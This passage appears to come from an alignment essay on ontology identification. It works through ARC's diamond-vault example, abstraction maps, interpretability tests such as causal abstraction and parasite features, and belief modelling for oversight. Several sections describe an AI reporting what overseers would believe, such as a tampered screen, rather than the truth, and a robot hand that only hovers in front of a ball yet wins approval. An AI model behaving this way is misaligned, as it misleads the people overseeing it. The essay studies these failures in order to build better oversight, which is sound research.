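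In the vault, even this standard can't be guaranteed from the ground model and the labels alone. Suppose the easy set is (1,1) and (0,0). If people mean the diamond, only the diamond map meets the standard. The screen map and the "at least one place" map both give "yes" for (0,1), where the vault is empty, and the "both places" map never gives "yes" outside the easy set. If people mean the picture on the screen instead, they give the same two labels, but only the screen map meets the standard. A method given only these inputs can't tell the two cases apart, so it can't be guaranteed to succeed in both. It needs further information, such as an understanding of the word "diamond".

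The researchers considered what would follow if a method did meet the standard. The designer could add the newly answered cases to the easy set and run the method again on a newly trained prediction model. Combining the maps, by answering "yes" whenever any of them does, never introduces a wrong "yes". If the method kept working for every larger easy set, the process could stop only when it had answered every case correctly, however strange. The researchers didn't prove that it would ever get that far, but they thought a method this powerful would have to encode a great deal about human values, even though its labels covered only factual questions.

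One of their examples is an operation that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. The dog looks healthy afterwards, but it will starve because its reversed molecules are incompatible with all the food on Earth. The same operation would leave a diamond as good as the original. It is unclear how a method that had learned "healthy" from ordinary dogs could tell that rotating a dog is harmless and reflecting it isn't. If the method refused to answer strange questions, it would need a way to tell which kinds of strangeness matter, and this again depends on what people value in a dog.

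Critics found two weak points. First, a map could return "ambiguous" in unclear cases, and a planner trying to keep the diamond safe could steer towards outcomes where the answer is clear. Second, the assumption that the method keeps working becomes much stronger as the set of cases grows. If that set includes cases where nobody knows what the question means, the assumption was doubtful from the start, and its odd conclusions are unsurprising.

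I think these objections succeed against the claim about values, at least outside strange cases. They don't weaken the vault example, because (0,1) is not strange. The vault is empty, and people would say so if they could look inside. Cases like this may matter most. In a talk also called *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argued that getting at a model's knowledge would go much of the way towards safe deployment of powerful AI, even if it worked only where there was little doubt about what the model knew or how to describe it.

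### Concepts that are harder than diamond

So far the concept has been a diamond, which has a precise definition. *A sketch of a value learning sovereign* considers human values in general. A "sovereign" is an AI that acts on its own understanding of what people value instead of carrying out particular orders. The post treats the human ontology and the AI's ontology as two separate models, each with its own states, starting probabilities, transitions and observations. A mapping function φ takes a history of the world in the AI's model to a probability distribution over histories in the human model. If people assign utility U_H to histories in their own model, then the AI's utility for a history ω is

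U_AI(ω) = E[U_H(φ(ω))],

the expected human utility of the translated history. This is the lifted reward R(s) = r(φ(s)), extended to whole histories and to uncertain translations.

One option in the post is to do without φ and let the AI plan inside the human model, where it would search for plans that people expect to work. It could then solve a logic puzzle whose answer people can check but can't find. But it would give up its better predictions, so a plan that relied on nanotechnology would seem useless if the human model didn't predict that nanotechnology has any effect.

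The AI could also assume that people's values are already expressed in its own ontology, as standard methods for inferring goals from behaviour do. Suppose a person gets a calculation wrong because they don't know about quantum physics. The AI must either conclude that the person wanted the wrong answer or explain the mistake through a theory of how the person sees the world. That theory would have to describe the human ontology and relate it to the AI's, so it would contain the missing map.

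The post's main example of a difficult concept is autonomy. Suppose that states in the human model include a number for how much autonomy people have. φ should then map a history in which the AI manipulates people to states where this number is low. The post calls this far less straightforward than recognising diamonds. Autonomy is partly a matter of values and may not correspond to anything useful for prediction, so a machine that learns only what helps it predict might have no ready-made concept of autonomy for φ to pick out. The post adds that φ must be right for nearly every history, since an AI searching for the best plan could settle on one that φ translates wrongly.

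This matters for abstraction theory because the transition condition is about prediction. A search for coarse states that predict one another well may never find a concept that helps little with prediction.

One commenter on the post doubted that autonomy needs special treatment. People predictably refuse things that would greatly reduce their autonomy, the commenter argued, so a system that learned human preferences well enough to reproduce human behaviour would learn this one too. In reply, the post's author largely agreed and came to see autonomy as a special case of the wider problem of whether judgements learned in familiar situations carry over to unfamiliar ones. I think this is the better way to put it. The reporter in the vault has the same problem when the screen stops being accurate.

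The commenter also argues that much human knowledge can't be described simply as facts about the world at some level of coarse-graining, which is a more serious objection to state abstraction. Facts about a dog follow from physical data and the laws of physics, but people don't represent or understand them that way, and the commenter would be extremely surprised if such beliefs worked only by coarse-graining. The author agrees that coarse-grained facts wouldn't be enough and expects that, in a good model with several levels, the high-level facts would probably not be a function of the low-level ones. If this is right, some concepts may have no abstraction map φ from ground states.

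They also disagree about whether ontology identification is worth working on. The author thinks it plausible that a small group could produce useful models for something like the diamond maximizer within a few years. The commenter replies that any full solution to alignment will have to deal with ontology identification, so solving a special case may not help. The only ways the commenter knows around the larger problem define everything in terms of human behaviour, and they would avoid ontology identification too. This argument is about what to work on, and the map could still be very hard to find.

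### Translation as the bottleneck

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on abstraction, has also treated translation between ontologies as the main remaining bottleneck. He thought much of the difficulty of alignment lay in translating human concepts into the AI's. He was confident enough about abstraction to say it was no longer a conceptual bottleneck for the rest of the work, though he didn't expect others to be convinced yet.

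Finding the map is easy when two models receive the same inputs and produce the same outputs, because a researcher can look for hidden variables that play the same role in both. But if one network learned from ordinary photographs and another from infrared ones, one may have to infer a quantity that the other observes directly. Matching their concepts then seems to require a detailed outside model of the world they share. People somehow manage without one, since they communicate concepts to each other all the time without a common theory of atoms.

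Wentworth thinks that clean correspondences between models probably exist surprisingly often. The hard part is saying what makes a correspondence good. Wentworth didn't yet know which criteria we should want it to satisfy, which ones the theory of abstraction predicts, or which ones hold in practice.

If someone who thinks they understand abstraction still can't translate a goal from one model to another, then understanding abstraction doesn't solve ontology identification. But criteria are part of what is missing, and a theory that supplies conditions on maps could help provide them.

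### Are the concepts already there?

However, language models can easily discuss diamonds, vaults and even autonomy, so they seem to have these concepts already. If they do, the map might be short and fairly easy to find.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, connects this to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts because of how the world is structured. If the hypothesis holds, most human concepts have a faithful translation into a strong AI's ontology, and the translation isn't especially long. If it fails, a faithful translation would be very long, designers would need great precision to get it into the system, and Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable. Wentworth expects the hypothesis to hold but sees about a 10–20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential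 pessimist about AI alignment, is basically right to reject it.

Yudkowsky replies that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the world it has to predict. He expects its concepts to match ours less well when they are about what one can do with things, and least well when they are "reflective", meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand" if it has nothing like effort. He considers human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

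About a year and a half later, Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking the way people do. But "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans. Another commenter extended the argument to values. Treating people as if they pursued goals is an efficient way to predict them, so an AI that models people well should represent their values fairly explicitly, and may even represent what they would value after more thought. The commenter compared this to predicting students' mistakes in a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer.

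This is a good reason to expect human concepts somewhere in a capable model, but it matters where they are. One participant in the discussion rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis but still expects powerful AIs to understand people perfectly well. Such an AI would predict the world with its own, more accurate ontology and also model the flawed ontology that people use.

In the vault example, the AI's model of the people outside would contain something like "they think the diamond is there". Since they see only the screen, this belief would depend on what the screen shows. A designer who searched the model for the human concept of a diamond might find this belief instead, and would then make the same error as the human simulator. To get the diamond map, the designer would need to apply what people mean by "diamond" to what the AI knows about the vault. The AI could have both without having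 combined them.

Wentworth illustrates the extreme case with an AI that simulates the whole world as quantum fields. It could predict people precisely because its simulation would include them, but its reasoning wouldn't use human concepts. The designers would have to specify its goal in terms of quantum fields. A sceptic in the comments asks why they couldn't just talk to the AI, since it could work out whether people would agree that something counts as "the company" and act accordingly. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, answers that the AI might do best in an exam by predicting what the graders will mark as correct, without working out what the questions mean.

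Another participant adds that predicting a real person's approval works only while there is a real person to predict. Once the AI acts where nobody is watching, "would they approve?" has to refer to something inside its model, and nothing in training checked what that was. I think the sceptic's best response is that real models learn from huge amounts of human text rather than starting from quantum fields, so training strongly rewards a good translation between their internal concepts and English. Wentworth doesn't expect a strong AI to simulate everything at the level of quantum fields either. The quantum-field example shows that predictive power doesn't guarantee human concepts, but it doesn't settle whether systems trained on human text have them.

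People in the same discussion disagreed about the evidence from inside networks. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI used sparse autoencoders, tools that re-express a network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. One commenter thought the results were close to conclusive, since most of the features looked like familiar human concepts. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, was related to San Francisco, Alcatraz and other bridges. The OpenAI paper's first author disagreed, because a feature can look clear in the examples that activate it most strongly but make little sense elsewhere. A neuron in GPT-2 seemed to respond to the word "stop", but it did not respond to most uses of the word, only to phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop". The 16 million features extracted from GPT-4 also left out a lot. When researchers replaced the model's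 activity with the version rebuilt from those features, the model performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Errors like these would affect a lifted reward. If a designer took the GPT-2 neuron to mean "stop" and built a reward on it, the reward would be wrong for most sentences that contain the word, even though the strongest examples all looked right. A few well-chosen examples therefore can't establish that a map is correct. Later experiments with networks give a better idea of how often such errors occur.

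Designers also need a way to make the AI pursue a concept once they have found it. Yudkowsky doubts that current machine learning can reliably do this even with an adequate map, and suspects that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about this step. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either. A former researcher at MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, recalls thinking that ontology identification was hard and absolutely critical when Yudkowsky was more hopeful. Yudkowsky thought that progress in AI would probably solve it, because carbon atoms in a diamond are a stable concept and "you don't forget how to ride a bike". So even a leading pessimist about alignment may not have thought that finding the concept of a diamond was the hardest part.

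A more recent proposal, *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, aims to avoid searching through an opaque network by producing a symbolic model of the world, even if the learning process isn't symbolic. It calls the problem tractable for a small group of researchers, optimistically within three to five years, and says almost nobody has worked on it with modern tools. Clear symbols should be much easier to inspect than patterns of activity in a network, and the correct map might be short when written in them. Somebody would still have to work out which symbol stands for the diamond and which for the picture on the screen.

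## Do the conditions single out the correct map?

How much the transition condition helps a designer choose between candidate maps depends on how many wrong maps pass it.

### Counting the maps that pass

There are 15 ways to sort the vault's four states into groups, including putting all four in one group and giving each its own. Nine of them satisfy the transition condition.

Only painting can send members of the same group to different groups. Each of the other three actions either leaves every state unchanged or sends all states to the same one. Painting sends both diamond states to (1,1) and both empty-vault states to (0,1), so the members of a group with only one kind of state all end up in the same state. If a group contains both kinds, its members end up in (1,1) and (0,1), which the condition allows only if the map puts those two states in the same group.

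A map passes if it never mixes diamond states with empty-vault states, or if it groups (1,1) with (0,1). Four groupings never mix them, since the two diamond states can be together or apart, and so can the two empty-vault states. Five groupings put (1,1) and (0,1) together, because treating that pair as one item leaves three items, which can be grouped in five ways.

A designer looking for a yes-or-no concept would care about the seven groupings with exactly two groups. Four of these pass.

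| One group | Other group | What the map tracks | Passes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,1), (1,0) | (0,1), (0,0) | Diamond in the vault | Yes |
| (1,1), (0,1) | (1,0), (0,0) | Diamond on the screen | Yes |
| (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) | (0,0) | Diamond in at least one place | Yes |
| (1,0) | (1,1), (0,1), (0,0) | Diamond in the vault but not on the screen | Yes |
| (1,1) | (1,0), (0,1), (0,0) | Diamond in both places | No |
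| (0,1) | (1,1), (1,0), (0,0) | Diamond on the screen but not in the vault | No |
| (1,1), (0,0) | (1,0), (0,1) | Whether the screen is accurate | No |

The test rules out three wrong maps, but three others pass, including the screen map. One of the three that pass singles out (1,0), a state that no action reaches from any other state. People would have little use for that concept.

The number of wrong maps that pass can also grow quickly with the size of the model. For example, a world might have ten yes-or-no features, with each feature's next value depending only on the action and its own current value. A map could then keep any selection of the features, drop the rest and still satisfy the condition, so 1,024 maps would pass. Ten of them keep exactly one feature, and the condition gives no reason to prefer any of those ten.

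### What people predict about the actions

So far the test has used only the machine's model. People also have a coarse model, and a designer can require the map to agree with it. Suppose people's model has two states, "yes, there is a diamond" and "no, there isn't". They expect waiting to change nothing, restoring to lead to "yes" and neglecting to lead to "no". A map fits if, under its labels, these predictions come true from every ground state.

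Restoring always ends in (1,1), so a map that fits must label that state "yes". Neglecting always ends in (0,0), so the map must label that state "no". The other two states can have either label, which leaves four maps: "diamond in the vault", "diamond on the screen", "diamond in both places" and "diamond in at least one place". The same four maps remained earlier, when people labelled the two states in which the screen is accurate. This time people had to know what the two actions do, but they didn't have to recognise any state in the machine's model.

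Now suppose people accept that painting has some definite effect in their own terms, but haven't said what that effect is. This amounts to requiring the transition condition to hold under painting, which rules out the "both places" map. That map labels both (1,0) and (0,0) "no", but painting turns the first into a "yes" and leaves the second a "no".

Of the three remaining maps, only the diamond map implies that painting leaves the answer unchanged. Under the screen map and the "at least one place" map, painting always leads to "yes". If people predict that painting leaves the diamond as it was, only the diamond map fits their prediction.

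That prediction singles out the correct map only because it includes the claim that painting doesn't put a diamond into an empty vault, which fails under the other three maps. Its other half, that painting doesn't take a diamond away, holds under all four.

So the conditions can single out the correct map, at least in this small world, but only if people correctly predict what the actions that separate the candidates will do. If people wrongly believed that painting filled the vault, the diamond map would fail and the screen map would pass. This is awkward for alignment, because the actions that separate a diamond from a picture of one are forms of tampering. ARC's report is mostly about tampering that people don't understand, and they can't reliably predict the effects of that.

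People also need to know which of the machine's actions is painting. Homomorphisms let the designer translate actions as well as states, which lets wrong maps fit again. If people's model has only the actions "wait", "restore" and "neglect", the screen map fits perfectly when the designer translates the machine's "paint" as "restore". A reversed diamond map also fits if it labels an empty vault "yes", swaps "restore" and "neglect", and treats painting as waiting.

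### A rock that computes

Philosophers have argued about a more extreme version of this problem for decades. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that steps through a finite list of states by fixed rules. For example, an automaton might alternate between states A and B. A rock's surroundings are always changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can therefore label its states in the first and third minutes "A" and its states in the second and fourth minutes "B". Under this map, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, as the automaton would.

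David Chalmers replied in 1996, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, that Putnam's map describes only what the rock happened to do, and that a system that implements an automaton must also make the right transitions from states it could have been in. The transition condition already requires this, because it covers every state and every action.

But Chalmers found that this demand is too weak. An object with a clock and a dial that someone can set at the start still implements every automaton that takes no inputs, since a map can assign the matching automaton state to each combination of time and setting. He therefore considered automata whose states have several parts, and required each part to correspond to a separate part of the object.

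The vault would have a similar weakness if each state also included a log of the starting state and every action since. We could then choose any rule for how two labels change under the four actions, even one where waiting flips the label. We could label the starting states at random, then find each later state's label by applying the rule for each action in its log. The resulting map would satisfy the transition condition and match the rule perfectly. In the original vault, no map could match a rule where waiting flips the label, because waiting doesn't change the state.

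With a log, people's predictions would fit some map even if the predictions were badly wrong, so a good fit would no longer be evidence that they were right. Correct predictions would still be useful. If people predicted the effects of all four actions correctly, 16 maps would fit, one for each way of labelling the four starting states, and all of them would agree with the diamond map after the first "restore" or "neglect". Models that learn from experience often keep a record of their past inputs, so this case could well arise in practice.

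### Swapping activity inside a network

Interpretability researchers often use a more demanding test, based on causal abstraction. They propose a simple algorithm and check whether interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, present the theory as a foundation for interpretability that would keep explanations from being stories unconnected to what happens inside the model. They are optimistic because researchers can measure and change every number in a neural network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy.

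In one standard task, a network receives four lists of numbers, x₁ to x₄, and should answer "yes" if the statements "x₁ = x₂" and "x₃ = x₄" are both true or both false. A natural algorithm works out each statement separately and then compares them. To test for this algorithm, the researcher runs the network on a base input where both statements are true, and on a source input where the first is false. They then copy the part of the network that supposedly stores the first statement from the source run into the base run. After the same swap, the algorithm would compare "false" with "true" and answer "no". If the network gives the same answer as the algorithm for nearly all such swaps, the researcher concludes that it implements the algorithm.

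In the strictest version, each variable of the algorithm has its own set of neurons, much as in Chalmers's remedy. But networks often spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers re-express a layer's activity in new coordinates, swap the values of some of them, and convert the result back. The function that produces the new coordinates, called an alignment map, must be invertible to allow this last step. Using new coordinates weakens Chalmers's remedy a good deal, because the parts now have to be separate only in coordinates that the researcher is free to choose.

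Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on this choice, the test is empty. Any network then matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, meaning that one could list them one after another. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input. The paper proves that this holds with probability 1 for transformers, the usual design for language models, when their weights are random real numbers.
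- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that clearly produces it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer and relies on there being more real numbers than items on any list. The inputs form a list, so the patterns of activity that a layer can have before any swaps in that layer also form a list. Each pattern can therefore get its own real number, and the alignment map writes such a number into every new coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the input and any swaps in earlier layers, so one can look up the value of any of the algorithm's variables from it.

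A swap combines coordinates from different runs, and the combination usually corresponds to no pattern that the layer would otherwise have. The alignment map can assign any unused pattern to this combination. The proof defines the map so that each combination gets a pattern that makes the network give the answer the algorithm would give after the swap. An unused pattern is always available, because uncountably many patterns lead to each answer and the construction uses only countably many. Every swap then has the effect that the algorithm predicts, because the map is built using the algorithm's answers.

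Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting. As with the log in the vault, the network supplies a complete record of the input and the map does the computing. Networks also raise a further problem. The alignment map determines what pattern of activity a swap produces, so each candidate partly determines the test it has to pass, whereas painting in the vault has the same outcome whichever map a designer is testing.

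The theorem doesn't make every claim about a network equally good, because a proposed algorithm must still give the right outputs. But of two algorithms with the same outputs, one can describe the network as representing the diamond and the other as representing only the picture, and ontology identification has to determine which description is correct.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps on real networks. They compared maps that kept the neurons as they were, linear maps (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), and invertible neural networks, which can be highly non-linear.

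The network for the task with four lists had three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, the accuracy of the swaps fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the two statements are harder to find there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

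The results for language models were more striking, because the non-linear maps aligned four untrained models with the proposed algorithm at 100% accuracy. In this task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, so the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one hidden variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The models had 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learn the task when trained. Presumably the untrained models' random layers preserved enough information about the text for the alignment map to solve the task itself.

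One algorithm for the task with four lists was harder to fit. It stores x₁ and does the rest in a single step. The theorem implies that a suitable map exists, but accuracy stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. With 1.28 million training examples, the non-linear map didn't exceed 55% even on those examples. With only 1,000, it passed 99% on them. This suggests that the map was memorizing its training examples and didn't have the capacity to memorize the larger set.

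Changing the test data showed that the maps for untrained language models did not generalise. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but shared some names with the training sentences. When the researchers tested on entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained model with 410 million parameters. On the trained version, non-linear maps still aligned perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. Testing on new cases is therefore a good way to detect maps that have memorised particular examples. It assumes that a real variable in the network has the same representation in new cases as in old ones, which seems reasonable for names.

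### Limiting the map

Another natural answer is to allow only some kinds of map. Using single neurons assumes that the network gives each concept its own neurons. Using linear maps assumes that each concept occupies its own direction or flat subspace in the layer's activity. If these assumptions are right, the restriction rules out a huge number of spurious maps without excluding the correct one.

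One experiment in which the researchers knew the right answer supports linear maps in particular. The statements "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" are logically equivalent but suggest different intermediate steps. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to store the intermediate steps of the first form in its second layer. In that layer, linear maps matched the first algorithm perfectly and the second at only about 75%. When the researchers trained a network on the second form, linear maps matched the second algorithm perfectly and the first at about 65%. Non-linear maps matched both algorithms almost perfectly in both networks, so they couldn't be used to tell which one a network had learned.

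But some concepts don't seem to fit the linear assumption. Researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and that some recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly. If a designer wants one of these concepts, a linear search may miss it and find a neighbouring linear concept instead.

In the vault example, suppose a network has one number for whether the vault contains a diamond and another for whether the screen is accurate. The screen shows a diamond when both numbers are 1 or both are 0, and no straight line separates those two cases from the other two, so a restriction to linear maps would exclude the screen map and keep the diamond map. If the network instead had one number for the picture on the screen and another for accuracy, the same restriction would exclude the diamond map and keep the screen map. Both networks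 contain the same information, so whether the restriction helps depends on which features the network stores directly, and a designer usually doesn't know this in advance.

One could penalize complex maps rather than ban them, accepting a more complex map only when it is much more accurate. The language-model experiments partly support this idea. In the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer alignment map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training. Maps with one or two layers needed a more fully trained model, and linear maps came close to working that well only at the end of training. So training made the algorithm easier to find, and a measure of complexity would reflect this.

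We lack a principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers debated the same question about probes, small models trained to predict a concept from a network's activity. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, penalising probes with longer descriptions, and comparing probes at many levels of complexity, but never settled the question. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

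A penalty also singles out the correct map only if that map is simpler than its rivals. In the vault, it would count against the "at least one place" map, which needs both digits, but leave the diamond and screen maps tied. If a model of human judgement is simpler than a direct translation, as ARC feared, the penalty would favor the wrong map.

### Parasite features

Linear maps have their own problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can join two unrelated parts of a network and make the pair look like a single variable. One part is a direction that distinguishes inputs, for example by whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The other is a direction that steers the output, for example towards making the next verb singular or plural. English verbs don't agree with their subjects in gender, so a competent model shouldn't connect these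 two directions, but the alignment map can.

The algebra is short. Let b be the activity in the base run and s the activity in the source run. When a researcher swaps one coordinate of an invertible linear map, the new activity is

b + [r · (s − b)] w,

where r is the direction that the coordinate reads, w is the direction in which the swap pushes the activity, and the dot is the usual product of two vectors. The map must satisfy r · w = 1, but r and w don't have to be the same direction.

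Suppose a network has one number for gender, −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine, and a second number that makes the verb plural when it is above 1. "The man" gives (−1, −2) and "the woman" gives (1, −2), so both get a singular verb. Suppose also that the coordinate reads gender, with r = (1, 0), and that the swap changes the network's state along w = (1, 2). The product r · w is 1, as required. The two gender values differ by 2, so swapping the value from "the woman" into "the man" adds 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4) to (−1, −2). The result is (1, 2), and the verb becomes plural because the second number is now above 1. The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, although the network never uses gender to choose it.

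The paper proves that such a map exists whenever the network has both directions and the two groups of inputs are tight enough. A swap between groups must push every state past the steering threshold, and a swap within a group must not push any state across it. Rotations are safer because they read and write along the same direction, so they can't amplify a small difference. But the paper proves a similar result for them when the two groups are far enough apart.

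To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers used maps that are only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole layer and then applies a linear transformation to two of the coordinates. They trained the maps on 400 pairs of sentences to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether its verb was singular or plural, and tested them on 50 new pairs. In Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, the maps had a strong effect, stronger than that of rotations alone. In Qwen2-1.5b, the maps made the intended verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the other at the best layer, compared with about 8 times for rotations. In GPT2-medium, both rotations and the more flexible maps made it about 12 times more likely, so the effect isn't confined to the more flexible class.

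The second task is more troubling because its hypothesis is plausible, whereas nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verbs in English. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a hypothesis from a benchmark for interpretability methods is that language models do so too. If a model has a "carry" variable, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of these sums right. The slightly more flexible maps found one that appeared to work very well.

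Several checks suggest that it is a parasite. The same method could make the carry signal change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy each time, although a real carry would not add 7, for example. Erasing the two coordinates from the model lowered its accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1%. The geometry also looked wrong, because inputs with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of the two-dimensional space while the answers changed along the other. For genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the same kind of map put the inputs in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

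This evidence isn't conclusive. Networks can compensate when someone erases a component, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the component was unused. Llama might also have a carry variable in a non-linear form that these maps can't capture, in which case the researchers found a false version of a real variable.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a feature spurious. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion, in which a map combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction with no downstream effect needn't be a mistake, because a real feature can lie partly along one. *Parasite Features* partly avoids this dispute by considering directions that may both be active in the model. On this view, their combination is false because the model doesn't connect them.

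### Which new tests would help?

For ontology identification, swapping might not distinguish a diamond from a picture of one. Suppose the screen is accurate in all of a designer's labelled examples, and the network has one direction for the diamond and another for the picture. Both directions separate the examples correctly. If some direction changes the network's predictions about what happens when someone opens the vault, a linear map could read the picture and write to that direction. The picture would then pass the test as the diamond, even if the picture direction itself had no effect on those predictions.

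New examples of the same kind wouldn't expose this. In another experiment, researchers gave Llama sentences describing a film or a meal as, say, excellent or awful, and trained a map so that the topic would control whether the model judged the sentence positive or negative. They then tested the map on nouns and adjectives that weren't in the training data. Swapping the topic still multiplied the odds of the intended judgement over the other by 37, on average. Different names had been enough to expose maps fitted to untrained models, but this map relied on a real distinction between topics, which carried over to new words.

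A better test would use examples in which only one of the two concepts applies, such as a vault with a diamond and a blank screen, or check whether the proposed variable can be made to control things it plainly shouldn't, as the researchers did with addition. Both approaches require knowledge of the subject. The researchers could recognise the false link between gender and verbs because they knew English grammar, and they grew suspicious of the carry variable because they knew how addition works. The vault example requires knowing that painting a screen doesn't put a diamond behind it.

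## Must the correct map satisfy the conditions, and how exactly?

A small change to the vault gives a world where the correct map fails the transition condition. A designer who discards every candidate that fails the condition could therefore discard the correct map.

### A guard who falls asleep

This example has no screen but adds a guard, who may be awake or asleep. "Restore" puts the diamond back, "wake" wakes the guard, and neither has any other effect. "Wait" changes nothing while the guard is awake, but if the guard is asleep, a thief takes the diamond.

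| Current state | Wait | Restore | Wake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond, guard awake | Diamond, awake | Diamond, awake | Diamond, awake |
| Diamond, guard asleep | No diamond, asleep | Diamond, asleep | Diamond, awake |
| No diamond, guard awake | No diamond, awake | Diamond, awake | No diamond, awake |
| No diamond, guard asleep | No diamond, asleep | Diamond, asleep | No diamond, awake |

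People care only about the diamond, so the correct map groups the two states that contain it. Waiting preserves the diamond in one of these states but loses it in the other, so the map fails the transition condition. Of the seven ways to sort the four states into two groups, only one passes, and it records whether the guard is awake. A designer who used the condition as a filter would therefore reject the correct map and keep the one that tracks the guard.

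The failure matters if the agent plans on coarse states. Suppose that each step ending with a diamond in the vault earns 1, that restoring the diamond and waking the guard each subtract 0.6, and that the discount factor is 0.9. The agent starts with a diamond and a sleeping guard. If the coarse model gives the grouped states equal weights, it predicts that waiting keeps the diamond with probability 0.5. It predicts that waking the guard keeps the diamond for certain, but only for that step, because the coarse states don't record whether the guard is awake. One safe step isn't quite worth the 0.6, so the best coarse plan is to wait while there is a diamond and restore it when it is gone. The predicted return is about 4.7, but in the real vault the thief comes every time the agent waits with a diamond there, and the plan returns about 1.9.

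An agent can instead use the map only to compute the reward, and plan over all four ground states. The lifted reward is 1 in both diamond states, which is what people want. The agent wakes the guard and then waits forever, which returns 0.4 + 9 = 9.4, the most any plan can achieve. The transition condition therefore matters for planning on coarse states, but the reward can match what people intended even when that condition fails. An AI that plans in its own detailed model, as in the sovereign post's main proposal, needs only the reward.

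A weaker requirement, that the groups can be split further until the condition holds, would rule out no maps, because the condition always holds once every state has its own group. Dean and Givan's algorithm does this splitting. Starting from the diamond map, it separates the diamond states because waiting affects them differently, then separates the empty states because restoring leads from them to different diamond states. A designer who already had the diamond map could learn from these splits that the guard matters.

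Human concepts probably fail the exact condition often. Someone who thinks of a car as simply "working" leaves out the charge in its battery, which affects whether it starts tomorrow. People can also be wrong about what leads to what. They can still care about the car or the diamond in either case.

### What a correct map still has to do

A correct map can't merge states that people value differently. Let R_H(s) be the reward that people would give ground state s if they fully understood it. A lifted reward gives every state in a group the same value, so it can match R_H only if R_H does too. Conversely, if R_H has a single value within each group, some r gives the right reward everywhere.

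"Value" here means what people want for its own sake. An owner would rather have a diamond with an alert guard than one with a sleeping guard, and the best returns from those two states differ (10 and 9.4). But the difference comes entirely from what happens later, which a planner can work out from the transition probabilities. So a correct map doesn't need to preserve optimal values either.

A designer can't check this requirement directly, because R_H on ground states is missing. But a designer can check whether the map agrees with human judgments and predictions wherever these are reliable, which a correct map must also do.

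Such checks work very well in the guarded vault, where two predictions and one judgment identify the correct map even though the transition condition rejects it. There are 16 ways to label the four states "yes" or "no". People correctly predict that restoring leads to a diamond, so both diamond states must be labeled "yes", which leaves four maps. They also correctly predict that waking the guard doesn't affect whether there is a diamond, so the two empty states must share a label. This leaves the diamond map and a map that labels every state "yes". One confirmed case of an empty vault rules out the second map.

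Suppose, however, that people don't know about the thief and also predict that waiting changes nothing. A map that fits this prediction must give the same label to "diamond, guard asleep" and "no diamond, guard asleep". Together with the other two predictions, this means the map must label every state "yes". The false prediction rules out the correct map and leaves only a useless one, so a designer needs to know which human beliefs to rely on.

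### Modelling what people believe

A designer can discard unreliable judgments, but a false belief can still be informative if the designer knows what it is. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In one of the experiments that motivate their work, an AI had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, but people watching the video thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. Someone who knew they believed this could interpret the feedback as approval of grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it.

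In the formal version, people judge a history of the world by its features. Let f(h) be the list of how strongly each feature is present in history h, b(o) the list of how strongly a person believes each feature to be present after observation o, and w the list of how much the person values each feature. Then

true value of h = w · f(h)

feedback on o = w · b(o),

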